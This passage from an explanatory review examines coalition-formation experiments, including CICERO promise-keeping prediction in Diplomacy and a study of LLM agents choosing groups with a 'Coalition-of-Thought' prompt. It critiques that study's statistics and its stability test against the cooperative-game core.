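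Kulkarni and colleagues then tried to predict which agreements players would keep. Their score multiplies an agreement's value to a player by that player's estimate of the chance that the other will keep it. They used the score to rank each agreement against alternatives for the same units, on a scale where 1 means the agreement always came first. In the automatically labelled data, agreements that players kept got 0.74 on this scale and those they broke got 0.26. A comparison method based only on CICERO's estimates of value gave 0.36 and 0.37, so it didn't distinguish kept agreements from broken ones. A player's expectations about its partner therefore seem to matter a good deal when agreements aren't binding.

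Seven people play, but every agreement in the study is between two of them. The method records a three-player alliance as several separate deals, so it can't detect a promise that depends on all three taking part.

### Language models choosing groups

*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) studied how six language-model agents form teams to answer questions. It modeled this as a hedonic game, in which each agent's preferences depend only on who is in its own group. The agents were two copies each of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024. Each agent had a score for mathematics, factual knowledge and logic.

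Guo and colleagues ran 400 episodes of coalition formation under each of six conditions. A group's worth is the average of its best score in each of the three skills, minus a coordination cost of 0.15 × k^1.3 for k members. The members share this worth equally. In each round, agents say whether they would rather be in another group or alone, and one of them moves. An episode ends when nobody wants to move or after 30 rounds.

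The main innovation is a prompt called Coalition-of-Thought. It instructs an agent to list the members' skills, look for gaps and overlaps, estimate how well each group would perform and the overhead of coordinating, and then state a preference.

| How agents choose a group | Stable episodes | Consistency of answers |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 28.3% | |
| By the highest immediate payoff | 52.1% | 0.71 |
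| Direct question | 41.8% | 0.64 |
| General step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% | 0.74 |
| Majority of several lines of reasoning | 62.7% | 0.79 |
| Coalition-of-Thought | 73.2% | 0.86 |

The paper gives no margin of error for the stability rates. If the 400 episodes were independent, the 95 percent margin would be between 4 and 5 percentage points. The true margin is probably wider, because each of the 200 questions appeared twice. Some of the rates are also puzzling. For example, 400 episodes can't produce a rate of 58.4 percent, because 233 stable episodes would be 58.25 percent and 234 would be 58.5 percent.

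With Coalition-of-Thought, stability fell from 82 percent for four agents to 57 percent for ten. Guo and colleagues conclude that stability depends mainly on consistency, or how often an agent gives the same answer to the same question. But they test stability by asking the agents about their preferences again, and an agent that keeps changing its answer is likely to fail this test whichever coalition it is in. Part of the relationship between consistency and stability therefore comes from the test itself.

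A more serious problem is that the agents' answers don't match the payoffs. The paper's formula and skill scores would give each agent between 0.51 and 0.57 alone. Members of the best pair would get only 0.19 each, and members of larger groups would get even less. An agent that followed the formula would therefore leave any group, and the only stable arrangement would be six separate agents. Yet the average group in the Coalition-of-Thought episodes had 2.1 members. Agents that chose the highest immediate payoff should have separated at once and been stable every time, not 52.1 percent of the time.

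The 73.2 percent therefore measures how often the models said they were content with their group, not how often they had no reason to leave it. Their answers may have reflected the actual task, where groups can help. Teams that mixed the three models reached 0.81 accuracy, compared with 0.68 to 0.76 for single-model teams.

### Would a group leave together?

Even if the preferences had matched the payoffs, the stability test would not have shown that the groups would last. The test requires only that no single agent wants to move, while the core requires that no set of agents could gain by leaving together. The test also lets an agent join another group without the consent of that group's members.

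In the surplus game at *a* = 0.8, the two tests give opposite results if every coalition has to share equally. When all three agents are together, each gets 1/3 and none wants to leave alone for 0. The group is stable under the single-agent test, although any two agents could leave together and get 0.4 each. Once a pair has left, the third agent would like to rejoin and get 1/3. That makes the arrangement unstable under the single-agent test, even though neither member of the pair would let the third agent back in.

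The experiments differ in which parts of coalition formation they include:

| Experiment | Can smaller groups form? | Do agents negotiate shares? | Are agreements binding? | Can agents leave together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funaki and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, before an offer is final |
| Shinoda and Funaki | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, before an offer is final |
| Zhu and colleagues | No | Only through their actions | Yes, if all accept | No |
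| Kulkarni and colleagues | Yes, in pairs | Only through their moves | No | Not measured |
| Guo and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |

The three AI studies therefore provide little evidence about how AI agents would behave in the surplus game, where they could choose their partners, negotiate shares and sign binding agreements. Language models could play Funaki and colleagues' 260-point game while a simple program enforced accepted offers. If pairs of models split the points equally, they might be reasoning strategically or copying a human norm of fairness. Taking away the refuser's right to make the next offer would help separate these explanations, because patient, self-interested players should then move from 130 each to 173 and 87, while players following a norm of equal division should still split the points equally.
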